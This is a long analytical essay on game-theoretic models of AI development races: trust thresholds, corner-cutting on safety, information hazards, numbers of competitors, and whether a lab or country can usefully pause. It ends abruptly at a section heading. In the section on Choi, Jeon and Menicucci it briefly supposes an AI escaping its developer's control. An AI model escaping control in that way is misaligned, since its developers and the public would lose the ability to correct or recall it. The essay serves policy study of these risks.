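Baliga and Sjöström show that a race can become certain even when each side thinks the other is almost certainly peaceful. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon, and each gets a payoff of zero if neither builds. Building costs a state $c$, an amount only that state knows. A state that builds alone gains $\mu$, and a state that fails to build when its rival does loses $d$. If $c$ is less than $\mu$, the state is a committed racer. Otherwise, it prefers that neither side build.

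Suppose that $\mu$ is 4, $d$ is 100, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The chance that a given state is a committed racer is then 5%. A state that thinks its rival will build with probability $p$ will build if its own cost is below

$$4(1-p) + 100p.$$

Each state knows that its rival has at least a 5% chance of building, so it builds if its own cost is below 8.8, which is true of 11% of possible states. Each state can work this out, so it now puts its rival's chance of building at 11% or more and builds at any cost below about 14.6. That raises the figure to 18%, and further rounds raise it to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both states therefore build, even though nine times out of ten neither is a committed racer. No time passes between these steps, because each government reasons through them before either acts.

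The result requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If $F(c)$ is the probability that a state's cost is $c$ or less, the condition is

$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible } c.$$

In the example, $F(c)$ is $c/80$, so the left side is $1.25c$ and the condition holds. Now suppose that 5% of possible states are still committed racers but nearly all the others have costs between 60 and 80. Fear of that 5% would persuade only states with costs below 8.8 to build, and almost no states have costs that low. Fear spreads through states that are nearly willing to race, so a few committed racers are not enough to start a race if everyone else is firmly against it. The spread also stops if either side's preferences are public knowledge.

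Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can reduce the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero if committed racers are rare enough, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In their solution, each state declares itself a hawk or a dove. States with high building costs say "dove", and so do the committed racers, who are lying. States with fairly low costs say "hawk", because they care most about knowing what their rival will do. Two hawks both refrain from building, while a hawk and a dove both build. Once the hawks have identified themselves, few of the remaining states are nearly willing to build. Fear would spread through such states, so their scarcity lets most pairs of doves safely hold back. Occasionally a peaceful dove holds back while its rival, a committed racer that also said "dove", builds.

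Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are less hopeful that talking will help. In their model, the countries are unsure about the technology rather than each other's motives. If the technology favours attack, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise they are in a stag hunt. Each country has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much the technology favours defence, and will race if that estimate is low enough. In one version of the model, a country with the lowest estimate at which any country would hold back thinks there is an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower still, in which case the rival will race. If the country's trust threshold is above 50%, an even chance of restraint is too low, so it races too. The same argument then applies to the next lowest estimate, and so on, until nobody holds back. Countries race even when they are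 certain that they are in a stag hunt and that their rival is certain of it too. In many versions of the model, letting them talk first makes no difference.

Acharya and Ramsay keep each game's payoffs fixed, however much the technology favours defence. In the worked example, the trust threshold falls as the risk of disaster rises, and it reaches 50% at a risk of about 52%. Fear would stop spreading at that point, and companies that thought the risk was higher could still hold back.

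Fear of a rival leads to a race only under some conditions. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that when one side acts tough, the other does too if the losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, the other side tends to back down, as in the game of Chicken.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a new kind of bomb was possible and pointing to signs of German interest in uranium. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research stayed small. Allied investigators confirmed this from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944.

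The fear was mistaken but not unreasonable. Coming second to Nazi Germany would have been so bad that even a small chance of a German bomb justified a large programme. Germany had not chosen restraint, however, so this was not a race between two rivals who both wanted it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around the end of 1944, when it was clear that there would be no German bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by 1945 the government had other reasons to finish it, including the war with Japan.

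The "missile gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within about four years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

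The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, then built up its long-range force and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. This fits the security dilemma better than the German case does, because a US build-up that began partly from a false fear gave the Soviet Union good reason to be afraid. The United States also built the missiles because its Air Force wanted them and members of Congress wanted the contracts.

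### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans describe AI as a race with China. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", described a race for global dominance in AI. In September 2026, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall.

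China wants to be a leading AI power, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary goal in February 2025, and in September he said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must master advanced chips and basic software for itself.

Xi also told the Politburo to emphasise practical applications, and warned that AI brought unprecedented risks. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to get people and industries to use AI, and targets more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements suggest that the government is more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in being first to superintelligence.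 They do not rule out a race, since governments have kept weapons programmes secret before. A policy of wide adoption also pays for chips and data centres that could train frontier models.

There is good evidence that China is competing in AI and that at least one large Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence at the expense of safety. The difference matters because a state that only wants to compete might accept limits on the most dangerous systems that a state committed to racing would reject.

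### Can talk of a race cause one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that describing AI development as a race might encourage developers to neglect safety and might make conflict more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questioned whether China was in the race to superintelligence that many Americans described. Such talk could cause a race by pushing a company's trust in its rival below the threshold needed for restraint. A company that is 65% sure of its rival's restraint holds back. If speeches about an inevitable race reduce that figure to 55%, the company races, and the speeches appear to have been right. Jervis makes a similar point about the stag hunt. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them doubt him, so they become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave first.

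Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies this argument to Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard objects that Amodei does not explain how a lead in models would become military domination, which would also require factories, energy and trained engineers. He also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An American lead that Washington sees as protection could therefore give Beijing a reason to act soon.

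China's reaction to Amodei's essay shows how hard it can be to tell restraint from rivalry. Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China. According to Exame, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual and said its real aim was to preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments were still planning talks that month on the risks of frontier AI.

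One objection to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is that China is a real competitor and would remain one if Americans stopped talking about a race. Bauschard accepts this, and agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. Race talk can cause a race only if the rival would otherwise have held back, so it does little harm when the rival is already committed to racing. But the missile gap shows that a real competitor can be much further behind than it seems. Bauschard therefore wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify which capability China would have, how long the lead would last and what China could do with it.

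## What makes rivals cut more corners on safety?

The games so far have offered two choices, racing or restraint. A company or state that is already in a race can also choose how much safety testing to do, running all of its planned tests, half of them or none. In most models, it chooses less safety when it strongly fears its rival's victory and when a small cut in safety is likely to decide who wins. The models disagree about whether a close race, better information or more competitors reduce safety. Most of these disagreements arise from one or two assumptions.

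### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum $\mu$. Each chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds anything.

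A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and $1-e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, $\mu$, sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution is worth as much as the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams if $\mu$ is 1, and a tenth of that gap if $\mu$ is 10.

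Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake it only by going below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth just under $s - \Delta$ to the laggard, and losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard therefore stays behind if

$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is, if } s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

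The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so with a lead of $\Delta$ and an enmity of $e$ it chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster is 80% likely. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.4. If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions at all, even if enmity is slight. The laggard never wins in this version of the race, and it creates danger only because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of it.

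Now suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same $s$, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - (1-e)s = es$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also costs it $\varepsilon/2$, because half the time it would have won anyway and now wins with a more dangerous system. Gain and cost balance at $s = \mu/2e$. With $n$ teams the cost is only $\varepsilon/n$, since each team would have won one time in $n$, and the gain is unchanged. Safety therefore falls to

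$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or stays at 1 if that fraction is above 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams take risks and strong ones mostly don't (with two teams, each chooses safety level $s = c/(1+e)$, up to a maximum of 1). The strongest team always wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

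| Teams | Enmity ($e$) | Importance of capability ($\mu$) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lowering enmity or raising $\mu$ never increases the risk. It is always at least as safe for teams to know no one's capabilities as to know them. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where spreading true information causes harm.

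Their other results have exceptions. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it is safer when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, as in the fifth row. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.67. More teams also usually mean more danger. But if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

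### Enmity and the laggard

The models' results are most consistent for enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Enmity may already be fairly low between companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies their model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a competitor's victory to a disaster if coming first is not a huge advantage, or if a disaster would damage the economy all the firms depend on.

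Enmity between governments can be very high. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Taken literally, his remark implies an enmity of at least 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would rather have the disaster than see its rival win.

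Researchers agree less about whether a close race makes safety worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' public race it always does, because the leader's safety depends directly on the size of its lead. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a close race can be safer than one with a leader and a laggard.

In one model, two states learn about a new military technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can build carries a high risk of a disaster that harms both states. Deploying a version one level below its knowledge carries a low risk, $\delta_1$, and a state at the top level can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, losing $-e$, and a disaster $-1$.

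Suppose the states are level at the middle stage. If both wait until the technology is safe, each wins half the time and can expect $-e/2$. Let $w$ be the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race at once. A state that deploys it escapes the expected loss of $e/2$ with probability $w$, at the price of a $\delta_1$ chance of disaster. Waiting is therefore the better choice if

$$\frac{ew}{2} \le \delta_1, \quad \text{that is, if } ew \le 2\delta_1.$$

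When $ew$ is below this limit, no state deploys early and there is no disaster. When $ew$ is somewhat above the limit, states that are level deploy the weaker version, but a laggard still waits because it barely understands the only version it could use. Catching up therefore makes the race more dangerous. When $ew$ is higher still, the laggard deploys that version despite the risk. Catching up would then make the race safer, because the laggard could get the same performance from a technology it understood better.

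Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those hopelessly behind give up. The main worry is a runner who is some way behind but could still win by cutting a corner. A leading state that sees this danger may also deploy its technology early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

The two models reach different conclusions because a laggard can do different things in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' public race, the higher score always wins, so a leader who sets its safety correctly is never overtaken. In Stafford and colleagues' race, a laggard can win by luck with cruder technology, and more knowledge makes a given level of performance safer. The second model seems closer to AI, where a company behind the frontier can still release a dangerous system. Neither model justifies helping a laggard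 as a general rule. Stafford and colleagues warn that a laggard with no hope of winning becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, and they think it may be better to reduce enmity or to pay or pressure both sides not to deploy.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, then in the safest equilibrium both states wait while one is ahead and use only the weaker version once they are level. If research cuts that risk below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already using the riskiest version. Risk compensation is less of a problem when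 enmity is high, because the states are then already using the riskiest version before any improvement.

### Knowing how far along a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information depends on tiny leads being decisive. If both teams know that they are almost level, and the higher score always wins, each has a strong reason to drop a few more precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption by adding luck. In a draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), team $i$ beats team $j$ with probability

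$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_i - k_j)}},$$

where $k$ is a team's score, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms (not enmity) and $m$ is how decisive the race is. At $m = 0$ the winner is random. At $m = 6$ a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As $m$ grows without limit the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to be worthwhile. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut more corners if they are close. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a $\mu$ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race was decisive enough that $m$ was above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge was safer, because teams that could see they were far apart stopped taking risks, whereas teams that knew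 only their own strength could never be sure the race was over. Races were safest when teams did not know even their own capabilities, but real developers know something about theirs.

According to the draft, a lead in the AI race counts for more if progress comes from training known methods with more computing power than if researchers still have to find the right method among many. The first case better describes the last several years of AI, which is a reason to take the information hazard seriously.

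The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the losers' systems can cause harm too, the danger rises because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because every team can rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in ways that a model of a race with a single move cannot capture. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it makes trust and agreements harder to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other over time, and pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

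*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The two systems are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, which can push both companies to release too early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This pressure grows as the systems become more alike, because a company that releases a safe system is then more likely to face a rival whose system is also safe, and so gains more by releasing first.

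Yet a company can also learn from its rival's release. If private testing is unreliable and the systems are very similar, each company may wait for the other to go first, and releases can come later than the two would jointly prefer. This result depends on everyone surviving a failure. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that the system then does no further harm. If an AI escaped its developer's control, the companies would have no later period in which to apply what they learned.

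### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda's explanation is similar to Tan's, that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe.

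Whether limits on resources help depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but when there are few firms they may also make it safer, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

One of the three economists had found the opposite effect of numbers a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes them more careful. In this model every player fields its own version of a technology and chooses how powerful to make it, $x_i$. Somewhere there is an unknown level of power that triggers a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends only on the most powerful version. If there is no catastrophe, player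 $i$ wins a prize with probability

$$\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is how decisive an advantage in power is.

All players end up with the same level of restrictions, even if some value the prize far less than others. A player whose version is weaker than the most powerful one can strengthen it and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger, so it catches up. Once everyone is level, the player who values victory most has the strongest reason to go further. If that player is content to stop, so is everyone else, so the others' caution has no effect on where the group stops. The most reckless level possible is also always an equilibrium, because a player who pulls back alone only lowers its own chance of winning.

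Polborn's main illustration is the fear, early in the Manhattan Project, that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity, which amounts to placing no value on the prize. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real question was whether the physicists had used the right model.

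Suppose the risk rises in proportion to the power of the technology, and that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If $\alpha$, which measures how decisive an advantage is, equals 3, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 2.6% with ten. If $\alpha$ is 30, the figures are 42% and 21%. In this example, the decisiveness of an advantage affects the risk much more than the number of players does.

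The models reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about when cutting one more corner endangers the player that cuts it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with no information, a team's recklessness creates danger only if that team wins. With ten teams, each wins a tenth of the time, so a team faces only a tenth of the danger its recklessness would create if it were sure to win. Cutting the corner still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. In Polborn's model, every player's system gets built, so a player that cuts more corners than the others always endangers itself, however many rivals it has. Cutting corners also raises its chance of winning by less when there are more rivals to beat.

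Polborn's version may suit a small increase in power by a developer already at the frontier. But it assumes that ten equally powerful systems are no more dangerous than one. That is hard to believe of ten separately trained AI models, since each could fail in its own way or fall into the wrong hands. The pessimistic answer is therefore more plausible for AI.

### How much faster competition makes them go

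None of these models measures how much danger competition adds in practice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts an estimate for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower usually reduces the danger, because safety research continues in the meantime and protects every later AI model. A disaster at any lab wipes out the value of every lab. Finishing a year ahead of a given rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5.

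A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. The danger here is the accumulated hazard, roughly the expected number of disasters over the whole period. If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, a month's delay is worthwhile whenever it cuts the hazard by at least $r$, the monthly discount rate. A lab that is racing needs a cut of at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

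where $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ is how strongly finishing early improves a lab's odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is $Nr$ instead of $r$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the value of taking the prize from the other labs. With three labs, Gan's numbers are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a racing lab slows down only if a month removes about 8.3% of hazard. Under a common rule 0.25% would be enough.

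| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, speed does not affect the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three labs, each counts all the danger it creates** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
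| **Two racing labs** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Four or five racing labs** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total. But the contest's share depends on which change comes first. If labs first start counting all the danger they create, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%. Neither the contest nor the uncounted danger raises the risk much alone, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will give three times as much weight to any gain from speed, including the prize.

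The ranking of the outcomes in Gan's model deserves more confidence than the percentages. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an unrestrained race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to about 4%, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs use half their computing power for research. The model can therefore help explain why labs would race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. The near-total halt under a common rule is partly a result of what the model leaves out, such as revenue from customers and the benefits of AI to everyone else.

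In the main version of Gan's model, each lab contributes a smaller share of a fixed industry-wide danger as more labs join, and each lab races harder. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs, because a disaster can start in more places.

Here too, labs offset part of a safety improvement by moving faster (risk compensation). If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it would fall only to 66%. Forcing every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk to 54%, and adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4%.

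When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than three times what a losing lab keeps when there are three labs, or more than eight times when there are four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. Drastic restraint does slow rivals, but only to a limited extent. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

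Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its discoveries about capability immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. This is consistent with the information hazard, since knowing that a rival is close is different from having everything the rival has. But publication would have to be complete and immediate, and foreign competitors would also get the discoveries. Stafford and colleagues warn that such openness could turn a competitor that is hopelessly behind into a capable one.

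### More promises to keep

Even if extra competitors made each party more careful, they would make an agreement harder to rely on. Suppose each party keeps its promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that every party keeps its promise is about 90% with two parties but only about 60% with ten. To match the reliability of two parties, each of the ten would need to keep its promise with probability of about 0.99.

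This can lead a party that wants restraint to race. The company with a trust threshold of 60% would hold back against one rival that was 95% reliable. It would also hold back against nine such rivals, since the chance that all of them comply is 63%, but it would race against ten, since the chance is then just under 60%. This assumes that a single defector among them would hurt the company as much as the lone rival could, and that the parties' decisions are unrelated. If one regulator enforces the agreement on everybody, the rivals are more likely to all comply.

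Larger groups also have a problem that would exist even without rivalry. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose ten laboratories have made the same discovery, and each wants to publish it only if that would benefit the world. Publication would actually do harm, but each laboratory's estimate of the effect is a little off, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly thinking it would be beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is then 82%, compared with 29% for two laboratories. No laboratory gains by going first or fears that another will, but a mistake by the most optimistic one is enough for the discovery to be published.

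The ten laboratories could almost eliminate the problem by averaging their estimates before anyone acted. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average would have the wrong sign less than one time in a thousand. Rivals could pool their estimates too, but each would have a reason to understate the danger of its own system. Even an accurate shared estimate would not stop a company that thought the prize was worth the risk.

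## Is “others will build it anyway” a good reason not to stop?

A company that thinks its technology could cause a disaster may keep building it because it expects somebody else to build it otherwise. This argument against unilateral restraint has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not this company does.
2. Whoever builds it instead will be no safer.
3. A company that stops loses its influence over how the others build it.
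4. A company that continues does not make the others go faster.

If all four premises are true, stopping costs the company its profits and doesn't benefit the public. Researchers make the same argument about their own jobs, and governments make it about their countries, but the premises are much more plausible in some of these cases than in others.

### A worked example

Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival are equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. The careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's has a 20% chance. If the careful developer stays in the race, the overall risk is 15%. If it leaves, the rival is sure to finish first and the risk rises to 20%, so the careful developer should stay.

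Now suppose competition hurries both developers, raising their risks to 20% and 30%. If the careful developer stays, the overall risk is 25%. If it leaves, its rival can take more time and the risk falls to 20%, so leaving is safer. The table starts from the original example and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 15% | 20% |
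| **Competition adds 10 points to each developer's risk** | 25% | 20% |
| **Its example makes the rival equally careful** | 10% | 20% |
| **Both finish, and either system can cause a disaster** | 28% | 20% |
| **Its departure creates a 30% chance that nobody builds the system** | 15% | 14% |
| **After leaving, it publishes research that cuts the rival's risk to 12%** | 15% | 12% |

The 28% comes from treating the two failures as independent. If they are, the careful developer adds a second dangerous system to its rival's rather than replacing that system with a safer one, so being more careful than the rival doesn't justify building it.

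If only the first system matters, let $a$ be the careful developer's risk, $r$ its rival's, $w$ the careful developer's chance of finishing first and $h$ the amount that competition adds to each risk. Staying is safer if

$$w(a+h) + (1-w)(r+h) < r, \quad \text{that is, if } h < w(r-a).$$

In the example, the limit is 5 percentage points. It would be 8 points if the careful developer had an 80% chance of finishing first, and 2 points if it had a 20% chance. The case for staying in the race is therefore strongest for a developer that is likely to win, but that developer probably also puts the most pressure on everyone else.

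The result also depends on the careful developer being right that it is the more careful one. If both developers have a 20% risk, staying in the race doesn't reduce the overall risk, and increases it if they compete. Two developers may each believe they are the careful one, and both will then stay.

### Would somebody else build it?

If a single American company stopped developing AI, it is hard to deny that others would continue. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on a general index of AI capability, with a Google model close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. If one of the three companies had stopped, the other two would still have had the staff, computers and investors to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share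 of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%.

All three companies can say that the others will build the technology anyway, and each can be right. But if each continues because it expects the others to, their expectations are part of what makes the technology inevitable.

The premise is weaker for the United States as a whole. About 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *America First*, a post written in response to the frontier employees' statement, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, since no other country can currently produce a frontier model. China would probably produce one eventually, but a US delay before then might be useful.

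Whether the replacement would be less safe depends on which developer it is. Two American frontier developers may differ little in safety. A company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be a more dangerous replacement because users can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the British government's AI Security Institute on the "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from such models.

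### How much time could a pause buy?

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, are American. The gap between them roughly measures the American lead, and therefore how long the United States could pause before China caught up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude reached that score 93 days before 3 December 2026, which puts Kimi about three months behind. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released it a month earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the score sooner with private models, so the real lead could be longer.

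Most other estimates are also longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that tighter controls on chips could widen China's lag to nine months.

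In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a two-year lead might allow about six months of safety work. At that rate, a three-month lead would allow about three weeks and a nine-month lead about ten weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic thought in May 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible, but only if the government closed gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

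These leads look short compared with the time safety work might need. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developents intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. Using up the whole American lead might provide a large part of the time required if Amodei is right, but very little of it if Lifland is, in which case the United States would need an agreement with China.

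A company that slows down alone has even less time. Anthropic couldn't use the American lead over China, because OpenAI and Google would pass it long before any Chinese company did. It could use only its lead over them, which was approximately zero in October.

The gap in months is also an imperfect guide to how long a pause could last. A laggard three months behind needs longer than three months to catch up if it has fewer chips and moves more slowly than the leader did. It may also have been relying on the leader to show which approaches work.

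### Does staying speed up the others?

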